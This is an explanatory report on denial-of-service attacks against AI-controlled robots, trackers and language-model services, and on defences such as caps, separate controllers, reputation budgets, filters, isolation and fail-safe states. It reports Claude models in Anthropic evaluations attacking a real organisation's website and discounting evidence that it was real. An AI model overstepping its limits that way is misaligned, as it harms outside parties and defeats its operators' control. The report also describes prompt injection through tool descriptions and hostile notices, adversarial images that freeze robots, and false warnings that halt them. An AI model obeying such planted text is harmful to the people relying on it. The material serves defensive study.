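Many agents get their permissions through tool servers, such as those that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). These servers give the model a list of actions and hold the credentials needed to carry them out. The model reads the tools' descriptions and results, so hostile text in either can steer it. If a server accepts requests without checking who sent them, an attacker can use its tools directly, without going through the model.

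Intruder reported in The Hacker News that more than 90 exposed platforms for managing agents, in sectors including government and finance, had a similar weakness. One platform hid its stored passwords from visitors, but a visitor could still have used the tools connected to them. Replacing the passwords would not have prevented this, because the platform would have used the new ones on the visitor's behalf.

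An operator can also grant access by accident, as Anthropic did while testing its models' hacking skills. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, among 141,006 test runs, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models had to retrieve hidden information from fictional targets. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One fictional company shared its name with a real website, and the models attacked the real site when they had trouble reaching the fictional target. Anthropic (2026) later reported a fourth case and noted that the same outside partner had built all four test environments. It concluded that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but it also faulted the models for acting recklessly and discounting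 evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to tell models what they must not access, instead of telling them they have no access.

### Stopping a robot without slowing its model

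An attacker who wants a robot to do nothing can try to make its model produce an output that means "stop". Gu and colleagues distinguish this denial of action from latency attacks because it requires no extra computation. Limiting the number of bounding boxes or tokens therefore doesn't prevent it.

Some robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns a camera image and a written instruction directly into movements. The model outputs movements as tokens, much as a language model outputs text, and one of its tokens ends the movement or makes the robot do nothing. In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) altered images to make the model choose that token whatever the user asked for.

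The attack alternates between two steps. It first replaces words in 20 instructions with synonyms to find versions that make the robot less likely to freeze. It then adjusts the image so that the robot freezes even with those versions. With each colour value changed by at most 4 on a scale from 0 to 255, the attack succeeded 95.4% of the time on the model OpenVLA, 73.3% on SpatialVLA and 59.8% on π₀. On SpatialVLA, changes of at most 1 had almost no effect, while changes of 8 succeeded more than 95% of the time on average.

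Freezing a robot also helps the attacker by keeping its camera still. An attack that makes the robot move wrongly soon changes the camera's view, which can make the carefully altered image ineffective. An operator may mistake a frozen robot for one that has finished its task. However, Wang and colleagues needed the models' weights, changed pixels directly and tested only in simulation.

*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) shows that short safety warnings alone, placed in the text transcribed from a robot's microphone, can stop simulated home robots. Some warnings were orders to stop, and others were reports of a hazard such as an overheating motor. The table shows how often the model stopped the robot in response to the six most effective phrases.

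| Model | One warning | The same warning three times | Three different warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 74.2% | 80.0% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 64.6% | 59.4% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 70.0% | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 38.3% | 29.2% | 79.2% |

Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of an emergency, even though one attacker may have supplied them all. The models could also check some claims against the camera image. A false report of a spill on the floor stopped the robot 2.4% of the time, averaged over all the models and defences, compared with 10.9% for a false report of an overheating motor, which a camera can't see.

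Telling the models to distrust everything they heard cut the average rate of stopping from 67.6% to 11.7% for the five most effective phrases. But with that instruction, all four models responded to fewer than 7% of real hazards. Qwen3-VL also kept acknowledging the warnings instead of working. It was disrupted in 98% of trials with an attack, but also in about 66.5% of trials without one.

Someone close enough to play a recording to a robot could usually stop it by standing in its way. The method would be more useful to an attacker who had broken into a speech-recognition service shared by a fleet of robots. Steinberg and Gal recommend hardware interlocks and checks outside the language model, but they tested only changes to the prompt.

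### The delivery robot with a separate controller

If the delivery robot's planner sends commands straight to the motors and the door system, anyone who takes over the main computer can drive the robot at full speed, and a language model that follows malicious instructions on a notice can open any door the robot has access to.

The operator could instead put a small separate computer between the planner and everything it controls. This controller runs no learned model, and the main computer can't change its software or its limits. It has its own distance and wheel-speed sensors, and checks that the robot could stop in the clear space ahead:

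v × t + v² / (2a) ≤ d

Here *v* is the requested speed, *t* the delay before the brakes engage, *a* the braking deceleration and *d* the distance to the nearest obstacle. With a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared, the robot may travel at up to 1.8 metres per second when it has 1 metre of clear space, but only 0.8 when it has 25 centimetres. For doors, the controller compares each request with a delivery list that the company has signed.

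| What happens | Direct control | Separate controller |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder on the main computer orders full speed towards a pedestrian | The robot hits the pedestrian | The controller limits the speed and brakes |
| The main camera's feed shows an empty pavement when someone is there | The robot may hit the person | The controller brakes if its own sensor detects the person |
| A hostile notice leads the language model to request another customer's door | The door opens | The controller blocks the request |
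| The planner freezes and sends nothing | The motors may continue with the last command | The controller brakes after a fixed time |
| A false warning makes the planner stop the robot | The robot stops | The robot stops |
| An intruder orders a turn into the wrong street at normal speed | The robot takes the turn | The robot takes the turn |

The controller can't restart a robot that an attacker has stopped, and an attacker can also make it stop a robot by creating a false obstacle in front of the distance sensor. The controller also allows any harmful command within its limits. The operator could block the wrong turn by adding a fixed map of permitted streets, but the robot then couldn't take an unplanned detour around roadworks.

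## Limits, isolation and safe fallback as defences

The separate controller limits the delivery robot's speed without working out whether an order came from an attacker. Operators can limit computation in the same way, by capping how many boxes, tokens or requests enter a compute-heavy stage.

The alternative to a budget is a detector that tries to recognise hostile inputs, but an attacker can keep rewriting an input until the detector accepts it. In their survey, Gu and colleagues cite an attack on reasoning models that evaded the tested detectors at least 98.4% of the time. A budget applies regardless of intent, so an attacker can't avoid it by disguising an input. It also restricts legitimate users whose requests exceed the limit.

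### Where to put the cap

Suppose a hostile picture makes the robot's detector propose 10,000 boxes. If the operator limits only the box filter's output, say to the best 300 boxes, the filter may make about 50 million comparisons. Letting only the best 1,000 boxes into the filter limits it to at most 499,500.

A filter could stop as soon as it had 300 boxes, after at most about 3 million comparisons. Gu and colleagues point out that the code behind the popular Ultralytics detectors finishes filtering before it discards the surplus. When Monteuuis and colleagues lowered that software's output limit from 300 to 10, the number of boxes reported under four attacks fell from 152–300 to 6–8. This protects the next stage from receiving too many boxes from any single image, but it doesn't show that the filter ran faster. A limit of 10 would also leave out real people on a crowded street.

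The distinction matters less for a language model's answers, because a limit on their length also limits the decoding work. Prefill needs a separate limit on the length of the prompt. An instruction to give a short answer isn't a limit, because the model may still produce a long one.

### A tracker that is on time but nearly blind

SlowTrack gets around a cap on boxes per image by filling the tracker's memory over many images. *TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) puts the limits inside the tracker. The tracker compares boxes with tracks in three rounds, and TrackShield caps the number of each before every round, at roughly the 99th percentile for ordinary video. In the main test this allowed at most 564 comparisons per image. When the tracker's workload looks abnormal, TrackShield also limits new tracks and deletes tracks that are young or weakly supported.

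The team tested it on a Jetson AGX Orin with a 50-millisecond deadline.

| Condition | Average tracks in memory | Tracking time | Missed deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 20.5 | 3.27 ms | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 1,678 | 139.90 ms | 100% |
| Attack, track limits and deletion only | 365 | 44.18 ms | 100% |
| Attack, comparison caps only | 490 | 12.62 ms | 79.6% |
| Attack, full TrackShield | 1.8 | 6.27 ms | 0.7% |

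TrackShield did not restore accuracy. In a separate replay of 400 images, the undefended tracker missed 8,263 of 12,075 real boxes and reported 189,508 false ones. With TrackShield, it reported 36 false boxes but missed 12,047 real ones, or 99.8%. The planner would receive an almost empty list on time and could treat the road as clear.

A planner that checks only for late outputs would therefore miss the failure. Activation of the caps is a better warning sign, because they took effect on every attacked image but on only 11.2% of ordinary ones. If they stayed active for about a second, the planner could treat its perception as lost.

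With no attack under way, TrackShield lowered a standard accuracy score from 57.57 to 56.51. A more sensitive setting lowered the score to 17.43 because the software deleted every new track.

A cap also protects only the processing that comes after it. When the team adapted TrackShield to a tracker that first computes a description of each object's appearance, tracking time under attack fell from 26.65 to 10.94 seconds. Nearly all the remaining time was spent computing those descriptions, before the caps applied.

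For TrackFlood, Gu and colleagues tried a simpler cap between the detector and the tracker. With the detector RT-DETR, admitting only 10 boxes per image reduced the slowdown of the whole pipeline from 1.08 to 1.01 times, but kept only 42% of the detections in unattacked images. The pipeline missed no deadlines at this attack strength without the cap, so the operator would lose those detections to prevent a harmless delay. With YOLO26, which reports fewer boxes, the cap kept 95% of the detections and reduced the slowdown from 1.17 to 1.10 times.

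### Reputation and filters for language models

A language-model service can also budget by user. In the system that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PD3F*, describe, each user has a reputation score. After each answer, the software compares the request's running time, use of the GPU, and input and output lengths with those of ordinary requests. Cheap requests raise the score and abnormal ones lower it. The server answers the users with the highest scores first, and a user's soft limit on answer length is

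L_min + (S / S₀) × (L_max − L_min)

where *S* is the current score, *S₀* the starting score, *L_max* the server's maximum and *L_min* twice the average answer length. If answers average 300 tokens and the maximum is 16,384, a user who has lost half the starting score gets 8,492. Beyond that point, the software makes the model increasingly likely to produce its end marker.

Under one attack, PD3F increased the server's rate of completing legitimate requests by nearly 500% compared with serving requests in order of arrival. The paper's conclusion that PD3F preserves normal performance when there is no attack holds for most of the six models, four of which finished sooner with it. But a 70-billion-parameter Llama model took 67% longer to complete the same requests (7,916 seconds instead of 4,750).

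The score can change only after a request has finished, and a new user starts with full trust. An attacker could therefore open a new account for each expensive request and always get the loosest limit.

*SHIELD* (Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2026) tries to stop hostile prompts before they reach the model. It compares each prompt's meaning with that of known attacks, then searches the prompt for known hostile strings, and finally has a second language model judge it. When an attack gets through, the system isolates the part of the prompt that caused the long answer and adds it to its collection of known attacks.

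SHIELD detected four kinds of attack with F1 scores between 95.3 and 100 out of 100. The F1 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. A much simpler filter that looks for improbable text scored only 36.5 on attacks written in fluent language, but it did slightly better than SHIELD on EOGen's prompts, with 95.8 against 95.3.

SHIELD's three checks take 97, 63 and 1,600 milliseconds. It can reject an attack at the first check, but a legitimate prompt has to pass all three, which adds about 1.8 seconds. In Miao and colleagues' simulation, the Chatter Attack delayed other users' first tokens by 18 milliseconds. For an operator facing only that attack, the filter would slow responses far more than the attack itself.

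### Deciding who may join the queue

Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *GateDrain*, studied the choice an operator faces when local devices send too many images to a shared cloud model. Their defence, Bounded Escalation, combines several rules:

- Each account has an allowance of five cloud requests, which refills at 0.69 per second.
- Unauthenticated users can't take the last 32 of the queue's 64 places.
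- The server answers waiting authenticated users first.
- An optional shared allowance limits all unauthenticated users together to 14.95 requests per second, after an initial burst of 20.

The team simulated the queue using processing times measured on an A100 GPU. The simulation included 12 authenticated and 13 unauthenticated legitimate users, and 25 attackers who each split their traffic among ten identities. The slowest 1% of admitted legitimate requests had delays at least as long as those in the table.

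| Policy | Authenticated users | All legitimate users | Legitimate unauthenticated requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Allowance per account | 1,730 ms | 1,729 ms | 1.8% |
| Priority for authenticated users | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% |
| Bounded Escalation without the shared allowance | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
| Bounded Escalation with the shared allowance | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

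The per-account allowance had almost no effect because each false identity stayed below it. Priority protected authenticated users by making everyone else wait longer. Only the shared allowance shortened the queue for all admitted users, but it also refused many legitimate requests. The 13 legitimate unauthenticated users sent about 6 cloud requests a second and the attackers sent 25. The shared allowance admits 14.95 of those 31, or 48%, and does not distinguish hostile requests from legitimate ones, so it refuses roughly half of each.

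The 85-millisecond figure also excludes refused requests, which the weaker local model answered at once. Those answers lowered the estimated accuracy across all legitimate users from 89.7% to 85.5%. Even without an attack, Bounded Escalation refused about 1.2% of cloud requests and raised the overall delay, as measured in the table, from 166 to 217 milliseconds.

The delivery robot could avoid most of this by authenticating itself, but its credentials would then be more valuable to a thief. The team did not test an attacker who held valid credentials.

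### Safety checks that an attacker can set off

Any check that can refuse a request gives an attacker another way to deny service. Some operators use a certifier, a program that tries to prove that no small change to an input would change the model's answer. If it can't find a proof, it withholds the answer. Gu and colleagues cite work showing that an attacker can systematically cause a certifier to withhold answers. The attacker only has to make the model's answer impossible to certify, even if the answer is correct. The false warnings that stopped simulated home robots also worked by triggering a cautious response.

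Prompt filters have a similar weakness when a model reads other people's text. SHIELD rejects any prompt that contains a known hostile string. Someone could put such a string on a notice, and a robot that copied the notice's text into its prompt would get no answer, even if the string had no effect on the language model.

Attackers can also target SHIELD's second language model. Sivaroopan and colleagues limit the length of its output and suggest treating a prompt as suspicious if the model reaches that limit. They also suggest storing such prompts so the first check blocks them in future. If nobody reviewed the stored prompts, an attacker might fill the collection with ordinary phrasing and get honest users blocked. Sivaroopan and colleagues don't test this, but they recommend human supervision before making the first check stricter.

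An operator can reduce these risks by having each refusal block as little as possible. A filter that rejects one document is less useful to an attacker than one that suspends the whole account.

### Separating users, permissions and networks

Giving each customer a separate machine is the most complete way to protect customers from one another. It stops Fill and Squeeze and the cross-user errors in serving engines, and it removes the shared GPU that Rowhammer attackers need. But it requires duplicate hardware. Ten customers can share one 26 GB copy of the 13-billion-parameter OPT model's weights, while ten separate servers need 260 GB and can't combine the customers' requests into efficient batches.

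Customers can instead share a machine under stricter rules. Wang and colleagues discuss several that would weaken Fill and Squeeze, though they did not test these defences at scale:

- A memory quota for each customer stops any one of them from filling the KV cache. It has to cover all of a customer's accounts, since an attacker can spread requests among several.
- Letting small requests go ahead of a large one that is waiting for memory removes most of the blocking. If the server favours small requests too strongly, people with long documents may never get a turn.
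- Holding back the answer and sending it in larger pieces hides the timing signal that reveals how full the cache is. The attack still works without it, but less efficiently, and users lose the smooth flow of text.

Per-customer quotas waste memory when few customers are using the server. If ten customers each get a tenth of a 100,000-token cache, one with a 20,000-token document can't run the model on it even when the other nine are idle.

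Separation within one organisation follows the rule of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975. Each program and user should have only the permissions it needs. For the robot, the program that reads door notices shouldn't be able to change the motor software, and the account that downloads maps shouldn't be able to replace the detector's weights. Network segmentation applies the same rule to connections, so the company's office computers would have no route to the robots' control interface.

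Access limits and network isolation can hinder staff when something unusual happens. An engineer who has to repair a robot at night, for example, may lack the permission or the network route to do it. Many organisations respond by creating an emergency account with access to everything, which then needs stronger protection than any other account.

### A safe state depends on the system

Limits and isolation can fail, so a system also needs a safe state that it can enter without relying on the suspect component. Something other than that component must trigger the switch, usually a timer that expires when no valid answer arrives.

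Setting the timer means balancing accidental stops against the distance the robot travels without an answer. Suppose the robot's detector answers ten times a second and misses 1% of its deadlines by chance. If the robot stopped after every miss, it would stop about every ten seconds. If it waited for three misses in a row and the misses were independent, it would stop by accident about once in 28 hours, but at 1.5 metres per second it would travel 45 centimetres during those three misses.

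| System | Possible safe state | When that state is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot on a pavement | Brake and call an operator | It has stopped on a road crossing |
| Car on a fast road | Slow down and leave the traffic lane | The sensors it needs to change lanes have failed too |
| Drone | Land | There are people below |
| Water heater | Cut the power | The building's pipes may freeze |
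| Electronic door | Stay locked from outside but open from inside | An ambulance crew needs to get in |
| Model that flags urgent hospital scans | Show the scans in order of arrival | An urgent case is far down the list |

Stopping is a poor choice for a car on a motorway. A driver behind it at 100 km/h who takes one second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 92 metres to stop. If the stationary car is just beyond a bend with 60 metres of visibility, the driver will hit it. The car has to keep driving long enough to leave the traffic, so it needs a second way of sensing the road that the same attack doesn't disable, which costs much more than a brake and a timer.

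A state that is safe for one robot may not be safe for a whole fleet, as Waymo's stalled cars showed in San Francisco.

### How far anyone has tested these defences

Gu and colleagues found no defence shown to contain an attack end to end, through several different stages to a final result such as a collision or a lost customer request. TrackShield came closest, but its guarantee covers only the comparisons inside the tracker.

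Their survey also concludes that nobody had evaluated the defences against adaptive latency attackers, who know the defence and design their inputs around it. The survey itself includes a partial exception, the GateDrain study, in which Gu and colleagues tried twelve ways of cleaning an image before the local model saw it, such as JPEG compression and median filtering. Against an attacker who ignored the cleaning, the best method reduced the share of images sent to the cloud to 85.6%. When the attacker took the cleaning into account, the share returned to at least 99.8% for all twelve. The strongest cleaning also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by up to 6.1 percentage points.

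An adaptive attacker can't push more work through a hard cap, but can make false items look more convincing than real ones so that the cap discards the real ones. The published figures for TrackShield and for TrackFlood's cap come from tests against attacks designed for undefended systems.

### What official bodies ask for

In April 2024 the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in five countries published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, advice for organisations running AI systems built by others. It recommends protecting network boundaries, verifying model files, restricting access to interfaces and weights, monitoring the system and planning for high availability. It is now mainly of historical interest because it predates Fill and Squeeze and the first Rowhammer attacks on graphics cards.

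In December 2025, the US agency CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and other national agencies published more specific principles for using AI in operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment such as pumps and power grids. The agencies ask operators to understand the risks, decide whether a task needs AI, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and failsafes. They advise against letting language models make safety decisions.

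Neither document is binding. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is also voluntary, as is the AI and cybersecurity profile that NIST released as a preliminary draft in December 2025. A customer or government department can make such advice binding by writing it into a contract.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to alter their outputs or performance, and lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make them robust. The people overseeing such a system must be able to stop it "in a safe state". These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

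The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most connected products, whether or not they contain AI. From December 2027, manufacturers must protect a product's essential functions against denial of service. Since September 2026 they have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Road vehicles mostly come under separate approval rules, so a delivery robot and a driverless car may face different legal requirements even if they run the same detector.
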